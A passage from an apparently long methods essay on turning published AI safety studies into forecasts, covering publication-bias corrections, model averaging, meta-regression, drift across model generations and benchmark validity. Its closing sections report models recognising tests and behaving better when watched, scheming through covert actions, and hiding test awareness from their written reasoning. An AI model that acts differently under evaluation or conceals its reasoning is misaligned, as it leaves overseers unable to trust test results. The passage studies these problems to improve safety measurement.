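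More generally, selection multiplies the number of studies at a given Z by the same factor in both groups. Comparing the groups cancels this factor and leaves a pattern that depends only on the true effects. With enough studies, this comparison determines both the distribution of the true effects and the publication rates.

The argument holds only if true effects are unrelated to standard errors and publication depends only on Z. In practice, analysts also assume a shape for the distribution of true effects, because even a fairly large collection of studies is too small to estimate the distribution without one.

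Six studies are too little data for this model. All six results are significant, so the best estimate of γ is zero, and the model's estimates below the significance threshold depend entirely on the results above it.

| Assumed τ | Average effect that fits best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | −0.21 |

No row of the table fits the data more than about 1.5 times as well as another, so we can't tell whether the training has a moderate average effect or a slightly harmful one. All three fit roughly a hundred times better than a model without selection, so the estimates are related to their standard errors, either because of selection or because small and large studies really differ. Ganong and colleagues suggest a minimum of roughly 30 estimates for this kind of correction, and few safety interventions have that many.

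Adding more studies does not fix the bias caused by a model's wrong assumptions. In *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, Schimmack (2026) simulated a literature with a true average of zero and a skewed distribution of effects. Half of the insignificant results were missing, and a study's chance of being published rose gradually with its power instead of jumping at a threshold. The uncorrected average was 0.13, and the step model changed it to 0.17. The model treated the skew as a surplus of insignificant results, so it raised the average when it should have lowered it.

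One safeguard is to plot the fitted model's predicted Z-statistics against the observed ones. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) describes this kind of plot, which can also show what the literature would look like without selection. In a simulated example where selection left 182 of 300 studies, this reconstruction matched the shape of the original 300. A poor match between predicted and observed Z-statistics is a good reason to reject a model, but a good match is weaker evidence in its favor, because very different averages fit the six studies about equally well.

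### Results from four economic literatures

Ganong and colleagues applied the selection model to four collections with dozens or hundreds of estimates each. Statistically insignificant results were 5% to 28% as likely to be published as significant benefits. The corrected averages were 12% to 21% of the simple averages.

| Literature | Publication rate of insignificant results | Simple average | Precision-weighted average, uncorrected | Corrected average (standard error) |
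|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job programmes: effect on employment | 25% | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.010 (0.016) |
| Unemployment benefits: effect on time out of work | 5% | 0.513 | 0.447 | 0.107 (0.089) |
| Cash transfers: effect of $1 on monthly consumption | 28% | 0.127 | 0.028 | 0.018 (0.005) |
| Nudges: effect on the targeted behaviour | 12% | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.005 (0.026) |

The 12% to 21% range overstates the effect of correcting for selection, because it compares the corrected averages with simple averages that give every study equal weight regardless of size. In the cash-transfer literature, a few noisy studies had very large estimates, and precision weighting alone reduced the average from 0.127 to 0.028. For nudges, a model with heavy tails and no correction gave 0.004, slightly below the corrected figure.

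The 0.79 from the six studies is already precision-weighted, so multiplying it by 12% or 21% would apply part of the correction twice. The corrected averages are 14%, 24%, 64% and 21% of the precision-weighted averages, in the order of the table.

Some of the corrected averages are also very uncertain. Only the average for cash transfers is more than two standard errors from zero. For job programmes, the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.04, so the true average could be anywhere from slightly negative to about half the simple average. The interval for the publication rate of insignificant nudge results runs from 0% to 137%, which includes 100%, the rate if there were no selection.

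The estimated publication rates also depend on the assumed distribution of true effects. The 28% rate for cash transfers assumes a normal distribution, and the 5% rate for unemployment benefits assumes a *t* distribution. Leaving the shape free lowered the first rate to 12% and raised the second to 13%. Ganong and colleagues warn that the method can be fragile and advise analysts to try other distributions and thresholds.

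### Averaging over the models

Since no one knows which assumptions are right, an analyst could fit many models and average them. Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2023) proposed this as *robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, or RoBMA. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (Bartoš and Wagenmakers, 2025) describes the current default, which includes six selection models with different thresholds, as well as PET and PEESE. The averaged models also differ in whether they include an average effect, real differences between studies, and publication bias.

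Each model's weight depends on how well it predicted the data. Suppose two models start with equal weight and the data are three times as likely under the first as under the second. Their weights become 75% and 25%. If the first model's estimate is 0.40 and the second's is 0, the weighted average is 0.30.

RoBMA can only average over the kinds of bias that its models include. *Quantifying Evidential Rigor in Meta-Analytic Corpora* (2026) points out that RoBMA's evidence for publication bias is not a full diagnosis of what could be wrong. For example, RoBMA would not detect that every team had compared its method with the same weak baseline.

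RoBMA's corrections can be drastic. Mertens and colleagues pooled studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The RoBMA team reanalysed the data in "No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias". Critics at the blog Data Colada objected that an average over such different nudges is meaningless.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* replied that the data neither supported nor refuted an average effect, and that some nudges might well work. The correction had lowered the estimate of τ only from 0.375 to 0.321. The *Rejoinder* also showed how a corrected average can serve as a prior. One study of sleep reminders, with 20 people in the relevant group, had found an effect of 1.18. The corrected prior for reminders (mean 0.005, τ 0.117) shrank that estimate to 0.07.

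#### The charge that RoBMA shrinks real effects

In *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on his blog Replication Index, Schimmack argues that RoBMA pulls estimates toward zero twice. The models that include an effect have a prior centred on zero, which shrinks their estimate when the data are weak. RoBMA then averages this estimate with those from models in which the average effect is exactly zero, and by default those models start with half the total prior weight. A true effect of 0.20 might become 0.10 after the first step and 0.05 after the second.

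He tested this on 100 simulated literatures. The true effects had an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.40, and only studies with a positive estimate were published. RoBMA's estimate of the average effect was 0.065 on average across the simulations. Its results gave moderate evidence that the average effect was exactly zero in 31% of the simulations, and moderate evidence that it was not zero in 6%.

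Bartoš and Wagenmakers acknowledge the mechanism, warning that a very wide prior on the effect favors the models without an effect and strongly shrinks the averaged estimate. They say their default priors work well in simulations and recommend trying others. In *Prior Distributions*, Bartoš (2026) explains how to remove the models without an effect, so that the software estimates the effect instead of testing whether it exists. Neither text is a direct reply to Schimmack.

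Removing those models would solve only part of the problem. In Schimmack's simulations, the models with an effect still gave only 0.13 on average. But he had removed every negative result, so the remaining studies provided little information about the centre of the full distribution, and any prior would have strongly influenced the result.

His own preference also seems wrong for forecasting. PET-PEESE gave 0.42 on the same data, and he defends this as the average effect of the published studies. A forecaster needs the average over all settings, including those where the intervention does harm, and 0.42 is twice that average.

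For a prior, it makes sense to remove most of the statistical models that assume an average effect of zero. The intervention may do nothing on any AI model, and that possibility deserves some weight, but it would be a coincidence if real positive and negative effects averaged exactly zero. The forecaster should also report the separate estimates, because an average of 0.06 and 0.42 hides how much they disagree.

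Such disagreements can reverse the conclusion of a meta-analysis. Hoppen, Cuno and colleagues found that comparing people with others changes their behaviour slightly in the desired direction. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals Evidence Against Social Comparison*, by Bartoš, Irsova and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. Hoppen, Cuno and colleagues defended their finding in *On the role of different publication bias adjustment methods in meta-analysis*.

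### How the methods do when the answer is known

In a simulation, the experimenter sets the true effect, removes some results and checks which method recovers the truth. Many simulations are run by people promoting their own method, who can choose conditions that suit it. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) tries to reduce this problem by testing many methods on four existing sets of simulations by other researchers, although Bartoš is a developer of one method, RoBMA.

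They found that ordinary random-effects averages, like the 0.79, had larger errors on average than simpler averages that ignore τ when weighting the studies. The simpler averages give less weight to small studies, whose estimates selection inflates most. For the six studies, the simpler average is 0.61, but the width of a prior centred on it must still account for τ.

For every method except RoBMA, a significant average effect was weak evidence of a real effect, because the other methods so often found a significant effect where none existed. One selection method behaved erratically when the simulated literature contained few or no insignificant results, as is the case with the six studies.

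Schimmack simulated 5,184 combinations of conditions to measure how often each method detects selection. The step model detected selection 77% of the time with 100 studies that met all its assumptions. The detection rate fell to 37% when the chance of publication rose gradually, and to 7% when, in addition, 40% of the significant results were false positives. That 7% is about the same as the rate of false alarms without selection. The step model's 95% intervals for the amount of selection contained the true value only about half the time.

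Schimmack recommends z-curve, a method he helped develop, because its intervals were reliable. But in the hardest condition z-curve detected selection only 5% of the time, so failing to detect selection is poor evidence that a literature is free of it.

Comparisons with large replications require no simulation. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared 15 meta-analyses of psychology experiments with preregistered, multi-laboratory replications of the same experiments. As Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint* explains, the replications were registered reports, so selective publication should not have affected them. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large as the replications did, and the three correction methods that Kvarven and colleagues tried did not help much.

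RoBMA's developers later tested its extended version on the same kind of comparison, and *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) reports that it did better than earlier methods. But 15 comparisons is a small sample, and a replication usually repeats one version of an experiment, whereas a meta-analysis pools many. Some of the gap between their estimates may therefore reflect real differences between the experiments.

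Correction methods can also indicate publication bias where none exists. *How Much Should We Trust Publication Bias Detection Techniques?*, a blog post, discusses research on replications whose teams based their sample sizes on the original estimates. A team that expects a small effect recruits more people, so small effects go with small standard errors even if every result is published. In simulations of this, the methods indicated bias and corrected the average too far toward zero. They also indicated bias in real databases of preregistered replications. The blogger agrees that the methods can be unreliable but disputes part of the argument.

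### Do AI safety papers meet the assumptions?

Safety teams probably choose sample sizes to match an expected effect less often than medical researchers do, because they often use a whole benchmark or as many prompts as their budget allows. Even so, the standard error of a log odds ratio depends on the size of the effect. Suppose two methods are each tested on 100 prompts per condition, and the model gives 50% unsafe answers without either method. A method that lowers this to 27% has a log odds ratio of 0.99 and a standard error of 0.30. A method that lowers it to 5% has a log odds ratio of 2.94 and a larger standard error, 0.50, because only five unsafe answers remain.

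The stronger method has the larger standard error even without selective publication, so Egger's regression would falsely indicate bias. Replacing the standard error with one over the square root of the number of prompts largely removes the problem. This change doesn't remove real differences between small and large studies, for instance if small ones use hand-written attacks and large ones use automated prompts.

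The assumption that selection depends on Z is also doubtful, because machine-learning teams often select on the size of the improvement instead. Suppose the true effect is 0.30 and teams publish only estimates above 0.50, however noisy. Published studies with standard errors of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40 will then average 0.54, 0.64 and 0.76 respectively. Averaging only the most precise studies gives 0.54, and the regression intercept is 0.46. Both are still well above the true effect, whereas the intercept was too low when teams selected on significance.

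Ganong and colleagues had to drop the job-programme studies that did not report standard errors. In AI safety, the forecaster can often reconstruct missing standard errors from the counts and then correct them for related prompts and variation between training runs.

For each study, a selection model needs both the standard error the authors calculated, which determines whether the result looked significant to them, and the corrected one, which determines how much chance error the estimate contains. If the authors calculated a Z of 2.5 and the corrected value is 1.5, the model should still treat the result as one that passed the filter for significance.

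Finally, selection can happen within a paper. Ganong and colleagues suggest this partly explains why they found signs of selection even among randomised trials, which researchers often register in advance. Cash-transfer studies, for example, can measure consumption with or without food, over a month or over a year. A safety team can likewise choose among benchmarks, prompts and graders. A forecaster who records each paper's headline result will introduce selection even if every study was published, which is another reason to choose results by a fixed rule.

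### A sensitivity range for small literatures

With fewer than about 30 estimates, the forecaster can try several values for the share of the uncorrected average that might remain after correction, such as 100%, 50% and 20%, and compare the results. The table does this for the six studies. Every row uses the hand-calculated standard deviation of 0.36 and assumes a model that deceives half the time.

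| Share of the average kept | Prior mean | Expected deception rate with the training | Probability that the training makes deception worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 | 31% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 40% | 14% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 46% | 33% |

The range reduces the mean but leaves τ unchanged, because selection has no consistent effect on τ. In Ganong and colleagues' results, correcting for selection halved τ for job programmes and hardly changed it for unemployment benefits, although both averages fell sharply.

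If the training is cheap and the team would use it even at 46%, the table is all the team needs, because selective publication doesn't affect the decision. If the team needs the rate to fall below 35%, the decision depends entirely on how much of the published effect is real, and the team should run a test before relying on the training.

To get a single prior, the forecaster gives each row a weight and averages. The evidence from other fields favours the lower rows. Government nudges had about 16% of the effect of those in journals, the psychology replications found about a third of the published effects, and three of the four economic corrections left less than a quarter of the precision-weighted average. Drug trials seem to suffer less, since a result that just reaches significance there exaggerates the effect by only about 15%. Weights of 20%, 40% and 40% for the three rows seem reasonable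 for a typical safety literature, but they are a judgement and nobody has estimated them. Then:

prior mean = 0.2 × 0.79 + 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.38

prior variance = variance within each row + variance between the row means = 0.129 + 0.053 = 0.182

The standard deviation is the square root of 0.182, or 0.43. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.2, which means a deception rate between 22% and 61%. The correction raises the probability that the training makes deception worse from 1% to 19%. With equal weights, the mean would be 0.45 and the standard deviation 0.44, so moderate disagreement about the weights matters less than whether to correct at all. A team with a lot at stake should start from the wider standard deviation of 0.45 within each row. It should also store the three rows separately, because a new test result will change their weights.

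The weights should depend on how the studies came to be published. If all six come from a programme that publishes every result, most of the weight should go on the top row. If they come from papers that each introduce a new method and report its best benchmark result, the bottom row should get more weight.

A team can also replace some of this judgement with data by rerunning a few of the published methods itself. Rerunning a training method is much cheaper than rerunning a psychology experiment. If five published effects averaged 0.8 and the reruns averaged 0.3 (invented figures), the reruns reproduced about 38% of the published effect. The team should choose the methods at random, since picking the most convincing ones would be another form of selection. It should also ask the original researchers to check the setup, because a rerun can fail if the method is implemented badly.

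## Adjusting the prior for a new model or setting

Even after a correction for selective publication, the prior describes a typical setting among the earlier studies. Suppose all six studies of honesty training tested small models in chat, and the team's next system is a large model used as an agent that carries out long tasks with tools. The between-study standard deviation, τ, covers only the kinds of difference that exist among the six studies, so it contains no information about the move from chat to agents.

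Dropping every study that doesn't match the new case would leave the forecaster with none. She can instead model how the effect depends on features of a study, such as the model's size and release date, the developer, the language and the type of test.

### Meta-regression

A meta-regression replaces the single average μ with an average that depends on these features:

expected effect = intercept + slope 1 × feature 1 + slope 2 × feature 2 + ...

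The rest of the hierarchical model stays the same, except that τ now measures only the variation the features don't explain. For a feature with two categories, such as chat and agent, the analyst codes one as 0 and the other as 1, and the slope is the difference in expected effect between them.

Suppose studies have found average effects of 0.9 for small models in chat, 0.7 for large models in chat and 0.5 for small models working as agents (invented figures). Nobody has tested a large agent. In chat, the larger size reduced the effect by 0.2, so the meta-regression subtracts 0.2 from the result for small agents:

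0.5 + 0.7 − 0.9 = 0.3

If each of the three averages has a standard error of 0.2, the prediction has a standard error of √(3 × 0.2²), or 0.35.

The prediction is a weighted average of the past results, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. Ganong and colleagues show that any prediction from a linear meta-regression can be rewritten this way, without calculating the slopes. The negative weight removes what the other two results have in common. Listing the weights shows a forecaster which studies her prediction depends on. She might find that her prediction for a new agent comes mostly from one large study of an old chatbot.

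The slopes are associations and may not be causal. If one company tests large models with hard questions and universities test small models with easy ones, the slope for size will include the effect of question difficulty. Slopes can also depend on a few noisy studies. In a review of job programmes, an unweighted regression suggested that programmes aimed at the long-term unemployed raised employment by about 7 percentage points more than other programmes. When Ganong and colleagues gave precise estimates more weight, the sign reversed, because the positive slope had come largely from two imprecise studies with effects above 30 points.

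### How far evidence carries

The prediction of 0.3 for large agents assumes that size reduces the effect by the same amount in chat and in agents. A *Gaussian-process prior* drops this assumption. It treats the average effects in different settings as correlated, with a correlation that falls as the settings become less alike:

correlation = exp(−(distance ÷ length scale)²)

The analyst puts the study features on a common scale and uses them to calculate the distance between settings. The *length scale* sets how quickly the correlation between settings falls with distance. Ganong and colleagues use length scales of 6.3 and 1.6, which give settings 2 units apart correlations of about 0.90 and 0.20, respectively. The prediction is still a weighted average of past estimates, but with a short length scale, distant studies get almost no weight.

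Their main example forecasts how much job training raises employment in the long run. The review contains ten estimates of this effect for people on unemployment benefits and none for the long-term unemployed, although it has short-run estimates for that second group. The table gives each forecast in percentage points, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | People on unemployment benefits | Long-term unemployed |
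|---|---|---|
| Meta-regression | 12.2 (0.3) | 9.4 (0.5) |
| Gaussian process, long length scale | 13.6 (0.3) | 9.6 (1.0) |
| Gaussian process, short length scale | 14.9 (0.4) | 5.8 (6.7) |

The methods roughly agree where direct evidence exists. For the long-term unemployed, the meta-regression gives an interval almost as narrow as it did with ten direct estimates, which is hard to believe. With the short length scale, the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 19 points. That forecast is also lower, because the model's prior mean is zero and little of the evidence bears on this group. In a safety forecast, the pooled average would be a more sensible fallback than zero.

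Even the wide interval is too narrow for a single new programme. Ganong and colleagues assumed a τ of about 7.4 points for the Gaussian processes. Several of the standard deviations in the table are far below that, so they can only describe uncertainty about the average effect of programmes of this kind. Adding τ² to the variance raises the standard deviation for one new programme from 1.0 to about 7.5 points with the long length scale, and from 6.7 to about 10 points with the short one.

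A forecaster should choose the long length scale only if she believes that the features act roughly additively, which in this example means that the gap between the two groups is about the same in the short run and the long run. She should choose the short one if she has a plausible reason to expect an interaction, even if she doesn't know its direction. Ganong and colleagues give reasons for both directions. Training may help the long-term unemployed more because they have lost more skills, or less because employers reject applicants with long gaps in their work history.

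The same doubt applies to large agents. A large model might be better at recognising that its honesty training also covers agent tasks, or better at misleading people without stating anything false.

The forecaster can set the length scale by considering how much a surprising result in one setting would change her forecast for another. If she would raise her forecast for agents by 0.2 after learning that the effect in chat was 0.5 higher than she had thought, her correlation between the two settings is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. For settings 1 unit apart, that implies a length scale of about 1.0. She can use a different length scale for each feature, since evidence may transfer well from small models to large ones but poorly from English to Japanese.

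### Larger models

The most encouraging evidence about model size comes from the automated training methods of Chen and colleagues. For each of ten alignment failures, they chose one of the leading methods and applied it to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. All ten methods still beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never optimised for, and they generally did at least as well as it in open-ended audits.

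This supports a fairly long length scale for model size, but only within a limited range, since even the larger models had at most about 33 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also chose each method partly for its score on the same benchmark, which favours methods that generalise well. With ten successes out of ten, the true success rate could still be as low as about 70%. A method can also succeed in this sense with a much smaller effect than before.

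The automated researchers rebuilt most of their training data from the target model's own answers, which may help a method adapt to a new model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a forecaster who expects such training should widen her prior.

Changing the test seems to matter more than changing the model's size, given that gains from optimising a single benchmark carried over poorly to others. Even the tests in which interventions generalised kept the cause of the failure constant. For example, a model may lie because a user pressures it or because its instructions tell it to, and Chen and colleagues warn that a fix for one cause may not work for the other.

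### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested interventions on teams of agents, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In each team, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. In a second task, teams built a news recommender, and the score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

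Teams usually scored lower than a single agent. One intervention made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system. The table gives the safety lost by using a team and the effect of having a safety lead, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis: lost by using a team | Sepsis: effect of the safety lead | News: lost by using a team | News: effect of the safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
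| Opus 4.1 | 5 | −1 | 15 | −6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 38 | 12 | 7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 79 | 3 | 5 |

The table shows that interventions transfer better between models on the news task than on the sepsis task, even though the model's identity explained more of the variance in safety scores on the news task (24%, compared with 5% on the sepsis task). These percentages measure how much the scores differ between models, with or without an intervention. If one model always scores 20 points higher than another, the model's identity explains a lot of variance even when the intervention has the same effect on both.

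A prior should be based on the effects themselves. On the sepsis task, they average 31 points, with a standard deviation of 30 across the five models. Chance accounts for only about 7 of those 30 points, assuming about 30 runs per combination. A rough predictive interval for a sixth model runs from a loss of about 30 points to a gain of more than 90. On the news task, the effects average 3 points, and chance could explain most of their variation.

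On the sepsis task, the safety lead tended to help most with the models that lost the most safety when used in a team. The correlation across the five models is about 0.9, though shared noise adds to it because both measures depend on the same runs of the unmodified team. The pattern makes sense, because an intervention can't restore safety that the team never lost. A forecaster could measure that loss on a new model before trying the intervention and use it as a feature in a meta-regression. However, the news task shows no such pattern, and five models from one developer are too few to establish a rule. They also can't show how effects differ between developers.

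### Other languages

Fukui (2026) reports in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that the effect of a safety instruction changed sign between languages. In each simulation, ten agents lived in a residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive. Some or all of the agents received the safety instruction, which was to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. The outcome was an index that rises with private monologue and sexual content and falls with protective language.

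In the first study, which had 15 runs per condition, giving the instruction to all ten agents lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. The 95% interval for Japanese runs from 0.06 to 1.92, so the harm could be very small. A second study with 1,174 runs covered 16 languages. The index fell in eight, including English, Russian and Turkish, and rose in the other eight, with the largest increases in Dutch, Italian and French.

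An instruction with no effect in any language would also tend to produce a split of eight and eight. Chance alone probably can't explain these results, though, because the changes have a standard deviation of 1.2 across languages, and chance would produce roughly 0.6 if runs varied about as much as in the first study. But seven of the 16 changes are smaller than 0.6 in either direction, so their signs mean little. Fukui grouped the languages by the sign of their first results, which guarantees a gap between the two groups in those results. Across the eight languages where the index rose, the average slope was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

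The index is also a questionable measure of harm. The difference between the groups came entirely from private monologue, which the software detected by looking for parentheses and asterisks. Sexual and protective content did not differ significantly. The instruction was always in English, and no native speakers reviewed the translations of the other material. In another test with three model families, the reversal in Japanese appeared in only one model. *Alignment Backfire*, the paper on language reversals mentioned at the beginning, appears to describe the same experiments, so a forecaster should count the two papers as one source.

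The evidence of harm in any particular language is therefore weak, but there is stronger evidence that forecasters can't assume English results carry over. A meta-regression would not have helped much either, because neither a country's individualism score nor the amount of training text in its language predicted the direction of the effect. Dutch had the worst result even though it is closely related to English. For an untested language, the forecaster should use a short length scale and give real weight to the possibility of a harmful effect.

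### Drift over model generations

Models also change over time, and an effect measured two years ago may have grown or faded for reasons that nobody recorded. If the forecaster has no view about the direction, she can add variance for each generation that has passed:

variance of the predictive prior = τ² + (standard error of μ)² + δ² × generations elapsed

Here δ is the standard deviation of the change in the average effect from one generation to the next. With δ at 0.2 and a gap of three generations, the standard deviation of the six-study prior rises from 0.36 to 0.50. This formula assumes that the changes are independent. If they tend to continue in the same direction, the forecaster should multiply δ² by the square of the number of generations, which raises the standard deviation to 0.70.

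The best evidence for δ would come from testing the same intervention on successive models. In the sepsis task of Srinivasan and colleagues, the effect of the safety lead changed by 38, −15 and 56 points from Opus 4.1 to 4.6, 4.7 and Mythos Preview. These changes imply a δ of about 40 points, and chance explains little of it. On the news task, the changes were 13, 0 and −2 points, which chance could mostly explain. Because δ can be large on one task and negligible on another, any single value for safety interventions in general is a guess.

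When the earlier studies tested different generations of models, the drift term also gives recent studies more weight. Suppose studies A and F tested the first generation, B and C the second, and D and E the third. With δ at 0.2, the weight on D and E rises from 49% to 62%.

One could go further and fit a trend across model generations. In the six studies, the effect falls by 0.49 per generation (standard error 0.15), a clearly significant decline. The trend also explains the differences between studies, reducing the estimate of τ from 0.31 to zero. The table below compares forecasts for a fourth-generation model, before any correction for selective publication.

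| How the forecaster treats generations | Mean of the predictive prior | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Random drift, δ = 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Trend, with a prior on the slope | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Trend, τ kept at 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Trend, τ estimated as zero | −0.08 | 0.24 |

The last row has the smallest standard deviation but is probably the worst forecast. It implies that the training will have no effect on the next generation, and extending the line one more generation implies that the training will raise a 50% deception rate to 64%. This forecast gives studies D and E weights of 58% and 103% and the other four studies negative weights. Study A found the largest benefit, but because its weight is negative, an even larger benefit there would make the forecast less favorable.

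Real data can produce equally absurd trends. A straight line fitted to the safety lead's effects on the four models from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview would predict a gain of 113 points on a 0-to-100 scale two generations later.

A reasonable compromise is to put a prior on the slope. In the third row of the table, this prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 per generation, and τ stays at 0.31. The estimated slope is then only −0.19. This forecast allows for a decline without assuming that it will continue at the full rate.

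In this example, selective publication could also have created the whole decline by inflating the published effects of the early studies, which are smaller and less precise than the later ones. Six studies are too few to distinguish this from real drift. If the forecaster first reduces the average to account for selective publication and then extends the trend, she may correct for the same decline twice.

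## Errors that all the earlier studies share

τ can't reveal an error that all the studies share, because it measures only disagreement between them. Suppose 50 teams test honesty training, each with a standard error of 0.25, and the true effects hardly vary, with a τ of 0.05 (invented figures). The average effect then has a standard error of 0.04 and the predictive prior has a standard deviation of 0.06, so the forecaster seems to know the effect on the next model almost exactly. But if all 50 teams used the same short questions, and the training works better on short questions than in real conversations, every estimate is too high by a similar amount and the estimates still agree with each other.

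Selective publication is one error of this kind. Others would remain even if every team published every result.

### The shared-bias model

The hierarchical model needs two more terms:

estimate = true effect + shared bias + study-specific bias + chance error

The true effect here is the effect in real use. The shared bias is a single unknown number, the same for every study. The study-specific biases differ from study to study and average zero, since any other average would belong to the shared bias. For *k* studies with the same standard error *s*:

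variance of the average = σ² + (τ² + κ² + *s*²) ÷ *k*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the shared bias and measures how unsure the forecaster is about that bias. κ is the standard deviation of the study-specific biases. Adding more studies shrinks everything in the brackets but doesn't change σ².

A meta-analysis can't separate τ from κ, because both make the estimates differ. The τ of 0.31 from the six invented studies already includes both, so the forecaster only has to add the shared bias. If the shared bias has a standard deviation of 0.20, the variance of the predictive prior is 0.0975 + 0.0313 + 0.04, or 0.169, and the prior's standard deviation rises from 0.36 to 0.41. The table shows the effect of adding more studies of the same kind.

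| Number of studies | Uncertainty about μ, no shared bias | Uncertainty about μ, shared bias of 0.20 | Predictive standard deviation, no shared bias | Predictive standard deviation, shared bias of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 24 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 96 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The uncertainty about μ can't fall below 0.20, no matter how many studies there are. The predictive standard deviation rises only modestly because τ is already large. For the 50 teams, the same shared bias would raise it from 0.06 to 0.21, so allowing for this bias matters most for the literatures that look most convincing.

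A shared-bias term with mean zero and standard deviation 0.20 treats overestimates and underestimates as equally likely. A forecaster who expects the studies to overstate the effect by 0.10 should also subtract 0.10 from the prior mean. If she wants to predict only the next score on the same benchmark, she should leave the term out, because that score will contain the shared bias too.

### Benchmarks as proxies

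The team wants to know how the model will behave with real users, and a benchmark score measures this only indirectly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, such as multiple choice and open-ended answers. For a model that gives unsafe answers 50% of the time, a fall of that size is a drop of 0.2 to 0.85 in log odds. If every study in a literature uses multiple choice, they all share whatever error that format causes.

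*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, checked whether pre-release tests predicted how GPT-5-series models would behave in ChatGPT. One set of tests reused prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, these tests predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

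Williams and colleagues also took a representative sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply. This method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour, which suggests that unrepresentative prompts cause much of the problem. The comparison covers only a few kinds of disallowed content, and it measures changes between models, not the effect of an intervention. But a team that compares a model before and after safety training makes the same sort of inference.

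Defences raise a further problem, because one that stops a fixed set of attacks may do worse against attackers who adapt to it.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common since early 2025. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The model may notice less when nobody asks, but in the alignment tests its own reasoning referred to the oversight process in 62% to 76% of transcripts, compared with 0.12% in real use.

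Models' awareness of being tested can seriously bias the estimate of an intervention's effect if the intervention makes them better at spotting tests, or more inclined to behave well when they do. Suppose a training method lowers a deception rate from 50% to 40% in real use, a log odds ratio of 0.41. In tests, the model recognises a fifth of the prompts as tests and never deceives on them. If it does this both with and without the training, the measured rates are 40% and 32%, and the log odds ratio is 0.35, which is close to the truth. If only the trained model recognises the tests, the measured rates are 50% and 32%, and the log odds ratio is 0.75.

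In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative. The trained models took fewer covert actions in tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, point out that the same experiments gave causal evidence that reasoning about being in a test reduces covert actions. Part of the measured improvement may therefore reflect awareness of the test. Models also mentioned tests more often after reinforcement learning that was meant only to improve their capabilities, so a safety team can't assume that awareness stays constant between two versions of a model.

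This has become harder to check. The usual method is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being in a test in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. A forecaster who looked only at the spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

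Donnelly and colleagues then trained an open model to put a § sign in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading a model's internal activations, and none reliably predicted where the sign would appear. So researchers can't yet discard the results in which a model recognised a test without saying so. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but in only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and in 15% of ordinary chats. These figures come from one specially trained model, but they suggest that the bias could be large on one benchmark and negligible on another.

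Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports that in July 2026 Apollo found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. The comparison is useful for ranking models, but it would not reveal an error that affects the tests of all of them.

The evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which it had little effect on open models, and others by Aranguri and Bloom in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention tests, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

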